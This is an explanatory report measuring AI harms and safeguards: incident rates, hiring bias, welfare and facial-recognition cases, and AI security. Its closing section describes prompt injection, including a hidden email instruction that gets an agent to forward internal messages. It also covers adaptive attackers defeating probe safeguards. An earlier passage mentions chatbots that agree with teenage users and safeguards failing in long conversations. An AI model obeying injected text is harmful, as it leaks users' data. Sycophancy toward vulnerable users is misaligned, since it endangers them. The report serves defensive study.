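The incident index has four parts: AIID entries that involve generative or frontier AI, lawsuits over such systems, and one series each for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's series averages the notices the company received under a European law, the content it acted against on its own initiative, and its reports to an American centre for missing and exploited children. Anthropic's series averages account bans and reports to the same centre.

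Trout and colleagues' usage index averages ChatGPT's weekly users, the monthly users of Google's Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, tokens processed (the word fragments that models read and write), and companies' spending on access to models. They first set each series to 1 in 2023 where data exist, and they count company spending twice in the average.

By 2025, the incident index was 3.77 and the usage index was 19.26. The ratio of incidents to use had therefore fallen by about 80%, to 19.6% of its 2023 level. Incidents still nearly quadrupled because use grew more than nineteenfold, and the ratio would have had to fall by about 95% to keep incidents level.

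When each data series was dropped in turn to check whether one source drove the result, the ratio ended between 11.2% and 30.9%. Dropping two series at a time also produced a clear decline in 35 of the 36 combinations. The exception left out both the AIID and the lawsuits, leaving only the companies' disclosures. These have hardly any data for 2023, and the incident index rose sharply to 145.8.

The tests show that no single series produces the decline. They can't detect an error that several series share, and under-reporting may well be one. Trout and colleagues suspect that journalists are losing interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine, and that this heavily outweighs the extra attention that AI receives. The AIID's editors could also hardly process nineteen times as many entries within two years. If the share of incidents that reach the index had fallen by four fifths, the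 true harm rate would not have changed. A drop that large seems unlikely, but if the share halved, the harm rate fell by about 60% rather than 80%.

Bans and removals are a poor measure of incidents for a different reason. A banned account may represent harm that has already happened or harm that the ban prevented, so a company that improves its detection adds to its own incident count. A single decision can also distort the trend. In 2024 OpenAI dropped a feature that let search engines find shared chats, and the bulk removal of links made up more than 80% of the actions it took on its own initiative that year. Trout and colleagues sensibly excluded those removals.

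Counting bans and removals this way probably makes the decline look smaller than it was, but the choice of usage measures may make it look larger. Company spending on models grew 25-fold, yet most of the incidents in the index concern consumers. Models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer inflate token counts, as does Google's use of AI in its search engine. Higher spending and longer reasoning don't necessarily create more occasions for harm. ChatGPT's weekly users grew only about sixfold between January 2024 and December 2025. Relative to that growth, a 3.77-fold rise in incidents would mean a decline of roughly 40% in incidents per weekly user, although the periods don't match exactly.

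One comparison uses incident and usage figures from the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell only to 87.5% of their 2024 level. Trout and colleagues think the decline was small because detection improved, which would hide a real improvement. That is plausible, but the figures are equally consistent with very little improvement.

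The index has only three annual data points, and several series lack the first. Trout and colleagues describe their result as directional and say it does not support strong conclusions. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which produced the analysis, and his co-authors include employees of insurers, brokers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Insurers gain if customers believe that AI is risky enough to need insurance and safe enough to get it, so their interest doesn't obviously bias the result in one direction. It is still a reason for people with no financial interest in the result to repeat the calculation.

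### What a falling average can hide

A harm rate, like a simple count, ignores severity. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss from a decision as the product of three terms:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × average severity of harm

The harm rate is the product of the first two terms. The third, average severity, is missing from every ratio discussed so far. If the 80% decline in the incident-to-usage ratio is accurate, a fivefold rise in average severity would cancel it. Srivastava and Sah give the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012, a loss that an incident count would record as one event.

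Trout and colleagues believe that the worst incidents are becoming more costly. They contrast an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with a 2025 case in which a solar company sued Google over false statements in its AI search results, which allegedly cost the solar company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Lawsuits over deaths have followed. Part of this trend would appear even if the typical incident had not changed, because the worst of 19 million uses will usually be worse than the worst of one million. There are too few court cases to separate that effect from a real rise in severity. The distinction hardly matters to an insurer, which has to pay for the worst case either way.

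The middle term, the chance that a failure leads to harm, can also rise even as models improve. Srivastava and Sah argue that it rises with automation because fewer people can stop a bad output before it takes effect. Suppose a better model halves its failures from 2% to 1% of decisions, but its owner removes the human check, and the share of failures that cause harm rises from one in ten to one in two. The share of decisions that cause harm then rises from 0.2% to 0.5%. Srivastava and Sah have no measurements of how strongly automation raises this chance in practice, and their formula leaves out misuse, which can cause harm without any system failure.

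An average over all users can hide a group for whom things are getting worse. The chatbot estimate combines all conversations, regardless of the user's age or which company runs the service. If teenagers accounted for 5% of the relevant conversations, and the share going wrong fell from 60% to 30% for adults but rose to 90% for teenagers, the overall share would still fall to 33%, the same figure that Mengesha and colleagues' totals imply for 2025.

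The example is invented, but Mengesha and colleagues note that most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers. They also point to services that let users talk to invented characters, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with what users say. The largest, Character.AI, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025, and OpenAI's test scores don't apply to it. Doubts about ChatGPT itself also remain. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) and *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) both reported failures in protections meant for young users.

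In several of the suicide cases, people had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that safeguards can break down in long conversations and that the company's filters sometimes underrate the severity of what they screen. OpenAI later reported over 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations, but the people who talk to a chatbot the most may still face a much higher risk than average.

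### Harms that nobody can set against use

Mengesha and colleagues also tried their method on cyberattacks, deepfake scams and wrongful arrests after face matches. They classified none of the three.

For cyberattacks, they asked how many large financial firms attacked with the help of AI suffered a data breach as a result. Yearly figures from the telecoms company Verizon show that recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 in the year to October 2024 to 50 in the year to October 2025, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall may not be real, because different organisations contribute data each year and the size of the firm is unknown in most of the sector's cases.

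The number of attacks is even harder to establish. Successful breaches made up 87% of recorded incidents at large firms in the first year and 96% in the second, presumably because firms deal with failed attacks internally. No source separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't, so Mengesha and colleagues had to assume that all sophisticated attacks now use AI.

Deepfake investment scams have better records of losses, but not of attempts. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and reported losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. The average loss per complaint fell from about $137,000 to $118,000, so severity is not rising everywhere. Only the 2025 report has a section on AI, which links about 4,400 of the investment complaints to AI. Without a figure for 2024, it is impossible to tell whether AI-linked complaints rose.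 Older surveys suggest that fewer than one in twenty victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or consumer organisation.

Mengesha and colleagues think it more likely than not that attempted scams are growing faster than successful ones, which would mean that people are getting better at recognising them. They rate this as a guess. The evidence on attempts comes from security companies' counts of detected deepfakes, which don't show how many Americans received a fraudulent offer.

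There are a few known wrongful arrests involving face recognition each year, while seven federal agencies alone ran about 60,000 face searches over roughly five years. State and local police run most of the searches and publish no overall total. Mengesha and colleagues instead estimated the share of places whose police use the technology, at about 24% in 2022 and 27% in 2024. That share would barely change if a department that already has the software searched twice as often.

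For deliberate harm, the rate also depends on the choice of denominator. Successful scams per attempt would measure how well potential victims and their banks defend themselves, while successful scams per use of an image or voice generator would measure how well its developer keeps criminals out. If criminals flooded people with fakes that few believed, the first rate could fall while the second rose. For cyberattacks, Mengesha and colleagues suggest that the authorities to which financial firms report breaches may already hold enough data for a classification. For scams, even an approximate count of attempts would have to come from the phone companies and online platforms that carry them.

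## Do safeguards against bias reduce discrimination?

Safeguards against bias often reduce it in tests, in some cases almost to zero. There is much less evidence that they reduce discrimination in real decisions, partly because the organisations that make those decisions seldom publish the data needed to check. Incident databases hardly record discrimination, so the evidence must come from experiments, audits and investigations of individual systems.

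### The main safeguards

Much of the bias in decision software comes from its training data. If a bank's staff used to turn down good applicants from one neighbourhood, a model trained on their decisions will learn to do the same. To counter this, developers can add examples of under-represented people and reweight the data so that some records count more than others in training. Deleting race or sex from the records is rarely enough, because a postcode or a college can stand in for it.

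To impose a fairness constraint, the developer adds a penalty to the training goal that grows with the gap between groups, for example in approval rates. This narrows the gap but makes the model somewhat less accurate. Employers who screen applicants with a ready-made language model can't easily retrain it, but they can instruct it in the prompt to ignore race and gender.

Audits and human review come later, when the system is producing results. An audit can reveal a gap between groups, but someone has to act on the finding to close it. A human reviewer can correct individual decisions but usually sees too few to notice a pattern.

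Anyone who constrains or audits a model has to decide which gaps between groups to make small, because closing all of them is often impossible.

### Why a score can pass one fairness test and fail another

ProPublica objected that the error rates of COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending, differed by race. The company behind COMPAS replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate regardless of race. Scores with this property are equally calibrated across races.

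In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that both sides could be right. When the share of people who reoffend (the base rate) differs between two groups, an equally calibrated score generally gives them unequal error rates. The invented example below has two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
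| High-risk label | 750 | 250 |
| Of these, reoffend | 450 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Low-risk label | 250 | 750 |
| Of these, reoffend | 50 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
| False positives: high-risk label but no reoffence | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| False negatives: low-risk label but a reoffence | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated because "high risk" means a 60% chance of reoffending in both groups and "low risk" means 20%. Yet people in group A who would never reoffend are four times as likely to be labeled high risk as their counterparts in group B.

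Chouldechova's formula shows why. If p is the base rate and v is the share of high-risk people who do reoffend, then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − false negative rate)

For group A this gives 1 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.9 = 0.6. If v is the same for both groups and p differs, the two error rates can't both be equal across the groups. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly.

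With a more finely graded score, a court could set a higher threshold for group A to reduce that group's false positives. But "high risk" would then mean a greater risk in group A than in group B. The base rates are also open to dispute, because court records show arrests rather than crimes. If the police patrol one group's streets more heavily, that group's recorded rate will be higher even if its members behave no differently.

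The theorem doesn't account for every gap, since a model can also be biased in ways its developer could have avoided. It does mean that the claim "we tested the system for bias" is incomplete unless the tester names the measure.

### Anti-bias instructions in hiring

Hiring experiments can avoid the problem of base rates. Researchers give a model two CVs that are identical except for the name, so the candidates are equally qualified and any consistent difference in treatment comes from the name.

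Karvonen and Marks (2025) used this method in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* to test whether instructions not to discriminate work. They asked models whether to interview each candidate and tried four instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. With a simple prompt, the gap in interview rates between black and white candidates was close to zero.

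The researchers then added details that a real employer might include: a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The instructions stayed the same, but GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash now favoured black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. For Mistral Small, a model with published parameters, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. The gap disappeared in the three commercial models when they had to reason before answering, but came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer who finds no bias with one prompt therefore can't assume there will be none with a slightly different prompt.

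Every gap favoured black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page was the cause, but removing it made little difference.

A recruiter would not have detected the bias by reading the models' explanations. In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, changing the candidate's apparent race or gender reversed the decision on 63 CVs, but the model's reasoning never mentioned either.

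### What newer models do

Later models show smaller gaps, at least with a simple prompt. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model received 24,024 pairs of CVs for entry-level jobs at large American companies and was asked for a yes or no to a phone interview. The design follows an experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 such companies and found that recruiters favoured white names by 1.6 points.

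The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names by 2.12 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no statistically significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

OpenAI's models show the clearest improvement. The gap went from 2.12 points in favour of white names in 2023 to 0.61 in favour of black names in 2024, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues think that developers first overcorrected a bias learned from the training data and then moved closer to neutral. This explanation is plausible, but only one of the 14 models dates from before 2024, and the experiment can't separate the effect of anti-bias training from that of other changes between versions. The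 prompts also lacked the descriptions of company culture that brought out the bias in Karvonen and Marks's experiment.

An average gap can also hide many individual reversals. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, the name changed the decision in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Most of these reversals cancelled out, leaving an average gap of 3 points. Some may reflect arbitrary sensitivity to wording rather than to race, but the candidate still misses an interview because of a name.

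How researchers design a test also affects the result. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) finds that these effects can be about as large as demographic bias. The direction of gender bias may depend on the job advertisement. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT's assessments of candidates reproduced the gendered language of advertisements in male-dominated fields.

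### Editing the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried a safeguard that doesn't rely on the model following an instruction. A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, called activations, and some patterns in those numbers correspond to race or gender. Their method removes the differences along those patterns:

1. Run the model on texts about people from two groups, such as black and white applicants, and average the activations for each group.
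2. Subtract one average from the other and scale the result. This gives a direction, u, along which the activations differ by race.
3. Find b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. While the model reads a new CV, replace each set of activations v with v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose the midpoint is 2 and a CV produces a value of 5 along the race direction. The edit subtracts 3 to bring the value to 2. It sets every other CV to 2 as well, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell the candidates apart.

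The edit worked in every setting Karvonen and Marks tried. The gap was usually below 1 point and always below 2.5, even where instructions had failed. The edit also helped when the CVs had no names but mentioned a historically black college such as Howard or Morehouse, although the researchers had derived the direction from other data. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

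This is strong evidence that a safeguard can reduce bias, because Karvonen and Marks compared the same models on the same CVs with and without the edit. But they tested the edit only on models whose parameters anyone can download. An employer who rents a commercial model can't reach its activations, so the model's provider would have to make the change. The study also covered only two racial groups and two genders, and it didn't test any real employer's hiring decisions.

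### Stereotypes that ordinary tests miss

Other kinds of test still find bias against minorities in language models, although the hiring results might suggest that it has disappeared. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts with GPT-4, which did well on standard tests. When a question gave too little information to say which person had done something, GPT-4 correctly declined to choose 98% of the time.

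The researchers then adapted a psychological test of associations. Each prompt gives the model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a list of words about home and work, and asks it to match each word with a name. The bias score is the share of the words matched with Julia that fit the stereotype, plus the same share for Ben, minus one. It is 1 if every word fits the stereotype and 0 if half of each person's words do. Across eight models and 33,600 prompts, the test found bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

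In a second test, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a black and a white job candidate and then had to recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. It tended to recommend the white candidate for the executive post.

The association test probably exaggerates the problem. It found the strongest racial bias with the words "black" and "dark", which have negative meanings in English unrelated to race, and weaker bias with African and Arab names. It also forces a choice few users would ask for. The decision test is closer to real use, and Bai and colleagues found weaker bias with it.

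The findings from both kinds of experiment can be true. Saying yes or no to a single CV is an obvious occasion for discrimination, so anti-bias training is likely to affect the decision. Dividing two jobs between two invented people resembles a writing exercise, and the training may not carry over. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports a similar difference. Larger models trained on more data expressed fewer open stereotypes but had stronger hidden associations, and the training that suppressed the stereotypes had little effect on those associations. According to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), reasoning may reduce hidden associations in newer models, but only some of them.

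### Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

Amsterdam combined several safeguards in Smart Check, a system meant to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation for possible fraud, and then tested it on real people. According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the algorithm used 15 data points, the city analysed it for bias by characteristics such as age and nationality, and an employee checked the applications it selected. The 15 data points excluded sensitive characteristics, and the city chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect.

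Early tests nevertheless found that the model unfairly singled out migrants and men, according to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*. The city reweighted the training data to correct this and began a pilot with live applications, but the model then unfairly singled out Dutch nationals and women instead.

Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the algorithm and data on how it had assessed real applicants. According to the account of their 2025 investigation on the Pulitzer Center's website, the city found that the system was still neither fair nor effective and then abandoned the project.

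Reweighting can make a model look fair on the records used to adjust it, but future applicants may differ from past ones. Records of earlier investigations also partly reflect whom officials chose to investigate. Either problem could explain why the correction did not last, but the cause is not clear from the public accounts.

The pilot limited the harm to the people in it, because Amsterdam measured results on live applications and was willing to stop. If the city had relied on its bias analysis of the corrected model, it might have put Smart Check into regular use.

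### New York's hiring-audit law

New York City tries to reduce hiring bias through Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. Employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias by race and sex within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using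 the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

Few employers publish bias audits or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. The law covers only tools that carry more weight than any other criterion or can overrule human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. A missing audit can mean that the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or has an audit it would rather not publish. Employers have a financial reason not to publish, since the maximum fine is $547,500 a year and a damaging audit could lead to a more expensive lawsuit.

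The published audits are also hard to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 of them and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit compares many groups, some of them small, so chance could produce some of the low ratios. Employers may also rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool. In some audits the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random, so the results don't show how the tool scores applicants.

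Missing data is the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. If the tool in the example above had also rejected 50 people of unknown sex, and all of them were women, only 40 of 150 women would have advanced, and their ratio would drop from 0.8 to 0.53. Gerchick and colleagues calculate that 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8 in this kind of worst case, compared with 28% if the missing applicants resemble the others.

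Enforcement depends on complaints to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which said in testimony on a later bill that it had not received a significant number. In December 2025, an audit by the New York State Comptroller found a likely reason. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls about AI hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. Applicants also often don't know that AI is screening them, according to a summary of the audit on the local news site 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

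The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. In May 2026, a city council member proposed an AI oversight office within the department (Hoodline, 2026).

*Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. Researchers could have found out by sending matched applications to employers inside and outside the city, before and after the law took effect. Lawsuits may now produce some of the missing data, because courts can order companies to hand over records. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software almost all of America's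 500 largest companies use, must face claims that it discriminated against black, female and older applicants.

### A rule that police officers did not follow

Police facial recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. Many of those faces will belong to innocent people, so as a safeguard, departments often tell officers to treat a match only as a lead and to find other evidence before an arrest.

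The best evidence on whether officers obey comes from the Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), which identified 75 departments that used facial recognition. Of these, 40 shared records of cases that led to arrests, and 23 had records detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the 23, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, according to Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics*. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) reports that in most of those cases officers also failed to gather basic information such as alibis.

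Fifteen of the 23 departments broke the standard at least once, so breaches were not confined to one or two careless departments. This figure doesn't show what share of arrests broke the standard. It also doesn't measure racial disparity, which would require the number of searches and false matches for each group.

Even an officer who looks for more evidence can be misled. The software is designed to find people who look like the suspect, and ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* warns that such a lookalike can also fool witnesses. If a witness picks the photograph that the software found, the officer seems to have two pieces of evidence, but both rest on the same resemblance.

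Two recent lawsuits concern police who relied on facial recognition even though better evidence was available. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that a man named Dillon told police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, that he had been more than 300 miles away when someone tried to lure a child from a restaurant. They arrested him in 2023, mainly because of a facial recognition match, and he was later cleared. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, traces the wrongful arrests in Jacksonville to officers who treated possible matches as sufficient legal grounds for arrest.

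The other case concerns Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024 for cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He alleges in his lawsuit that the department's policy did not allow a face recognition match to establish a suspect's identity. The detective denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit, writing that there was "good reason" to think no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) adds that a committee in New Jersey has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. Such a law could prevent wrongful arrests, provided that officers tell the judge how they identified the suspect.

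## Do security measures keep attackers out of AI systems?

Attackers look for ways around any safeguard, which makes security harder to test than bias. The most resistant AI models now withstand nearly all ready-made attacks, but in some tests an attacker who adapts and keeps trying still succeeds in almost every scenario. Many companies suffer breaches of their AI systems for simpler reasons, such as a badly configured cloud service.

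### Ordinary weaknesses around AI

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studies data breaches each year with IBM's sponsorship. Its latest study covers 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% of them reported a breach aimed at their AI models or applications (IBM, 2026).

The most common causes were in the systems around the model. In 27% of cases, attackers compromised an application, a plug-in or an API (an interface that lets one program use another). Another 27% involved misconfigured cloud services. Someone who steals the key to an API can query the model and the data behind it like any authorised user, without tricking the model.

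According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), organisations had such incidents at similar rates whether they used open-source models or bought AI from a vendor. Switching to a model that resists attacks better would therefore do little to prevent this kind of breach.

Companies can also lose control of their data without an attack, because more employees use AI. Security Boulevard's *The AI Governance Gap* (2026) cites Verizon's latest breach report, in which the share of regular AI users rose from 15% to 45% within a year. Verizon found that 67% of employees reach AI services on company devices through non-company accounts, and that they upload source code to unauthorised services more than any other kind of data. Access controls on the company's own AI system can't protect code that an employee has pasted into a private chatbot account. Cybersecurity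 Dive reports that the share of security incidents involving "shadow AI", the use of unapproved tools, more than doubled to 43% in IBM's study, although accounts of the study differ on whether this is a share of incidents or of organisations.

Basic oversight seems to have weakened at the same time. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that 38% of the organisations in IBM's study required IT department approval before deploying AI, down from 45% the year before. The share with no governance to manage AI or detect shadow AI rose from 63% to 68%.

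These figures may be compatible with Stanford's survey, in which only 11% of businesses had no responsible AI policy. IBM studied only organisations that had suffered a breach, and a company can have a written policy without checking which tools its staff use.

### How much do access controls help?

In IBM's study, 92% of the organisations that had an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI, which limit who may use a system and what they may do with it. Such controls would not necessarily have prevented most of the breaches, because organisations that had no AI-related breach may lack them just as often.

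If 92% of all organisations lack access controls for AI, the victims are no different from everyone else, and the figure gives no sign that the controls help. If only 60% of all organisations lack them, those without controls suffer AI-related breaches at almost eight times the rate of the others:

(0.92 ÷ 0.60) / (0.08 ÷ 0.40) ≈ 7.7

IBM reports that only 40% of its whole sample used access controls on AI models and data. But that figure can't supply the missing information, because every organisation in the sample had suffered some kind of breach. In the invented example below, the controls have no effect on AI-related breaches, and it shows how such a sample could mislead.

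| | With access controls | Without access controls |
|---|---|---|
| All organisations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| AI-related breach | 20 | 20 |
| Other breaches only | 380 | 80 |
| Organisations in a study of breaches | 400 | 100 |
| Share of these with an AI-related breach | 5% | 20% |

In a study of the 500 breached organisations, access controls would appear to cut the risk by three quarters. This overstates the benefit because organisations with controls suffer more breaches of other kinds, perhaps because they are larger and attract more attackers. If they were instead more careful in general and suffered fewer other breaches, the study would understate the benefit.

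The word "proper" is another difficulty, because an organisation that has just lost data is likely to decide its controls were inadequate, even if it would have called them adequate a month earlier. IBM also sells data security software, so it benefits if customers believe they lack protection.

Access controls very probably help, since a stolen key does less damage if it gives access to less, but the 92% figure doesn't measure how much they help.

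### Why models follow instructions in other people's text

Prompt injection is an attack particular to AI. The attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user is usually the victim rather than the attacker.

Anthropic gives an example in the September 2026 system card, or testing report, for its Claude Fable 5.1 model. An attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages to a certain address. The recipient asks an AI agent, a system that can take actions such as sending messages, to summarise the inbox. The agent reads the hidden instructions and may forward the messages. The attacker needs no password because the agent already has the user's permission to read and send mail.

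The weakness arises because the developer's rules, the user's request and the email all reach the language model as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Markers can show where each part begins, but they are also tokens. The model has learned from examples to give some parts more weight than others, but no fixed rule stops text in the email from influencing what it does next.

Databases once had a similar problem. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and poorly written programs ran them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database treats whatever the visitor typed as data. A language model has no equivalent separation, because the same computation processes both the request and the document. Training can make the model far less likely to follow instructions in the document, but can't rule it out.

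Developers also can't train a model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document. A user may ask an agent to carry out the tasks listed in a manager's email, and a programmer may want it to follow a project's installation guide. The model has to judge which instructions the user would want it to follow, but attackers write theirs to look legitimate. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

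### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A low success rate can still leave users exposed, because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and about a 63% chance in 100 attempts. To keep the risk over 100 attempts to 1%, a developer would have to reduce the success rate of each attempt to about 0.01%.

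Real attempts are not independent, and in two sets of tests, repetition helped the attacker less than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older model at one, 10 and 100 attempts, and Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 as a browser agent allow a similar comparison.

| Model | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted chance of a success | Measured |
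|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, browser, without safeguards | 2.64% | 10 | 23% | 9% |

In the browser test, all 29 successful attempts occurred in 10 of the 110 scenarios. An attack that has worked once in a situation will often work there again, while it fails every time in others.

When AI agents tend to fail together, an attack is less likely to succeed anywhere, but it can have more victims when it does. Suppose an attacker sends the same malicious email to 1,000 people, and each person's agent has a 0.1% chance of obeying it. If the agents react independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one obeys, but it would be unusual for several to do so. If all the agents run the same model and react identically, there is only a 0.1% chance that the attack succeeds, but if it does, all 1,000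 people lose their data. The expected number of victims is one in both cases.

Attackers can also learn from their failures, which raises their success rate from one attempt to the next. The formula then underestimates the risk if p is measured on the first attempt.

### How far defences have improved

The security firm Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people write prompt injections against leading models. With AI developers and British and American government institutes, it built a benchmark from 1,804 of the attacks that succeeded against several models. The benchmark covers 37 scenarios, in which the attacks are meant to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money.

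On this benchmark, Anthropic reports that an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the chance was 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. Gray Swan tested Claude without its special safeguards against prompt injection, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour Anthropic.

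Successive Claude models have improved quickly, but a falling score on an old set of attacks can exaggerate progress. The Decoder reports that on an earlier version of the benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. On the newer version, Opus 5's rate was 4.8%, more than twice as high, after its developer added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports.

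Many published defences have failed once testers adapted their attacks to them. Anthropic's own adaptive tests show how much the results depend on the attacker. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It later built a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table shows the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded against Fable 5.1.

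| Test | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | 200 | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's screen | 200 | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing, attacks written against an older model | 10 | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The safeguards in the coding tests were probes, which are programs that inspect what the agent has just read and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Against the stronger attacker, they reduced the share of successful attempts from 57% to 13%, but 200 attempts were still enough to break 36 scenarios.

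Anthropic calls this a permissive test because the attacker practised on the same scenarios it was later scored on. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. The result is closer to a worst case than to a typical attack, though anyone can practise on their own copy of a widely sold product.

The stronger attacker also reversed the ranking of two models. The weaker attacker succeeded in 9% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 3% against Opus 5, both without probes. The stronger attacker succeeded in 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 91% against Opus 5. A company that chose between the models based on the weaker test would have picked Opus 5, which did worse against the stronger attacker.

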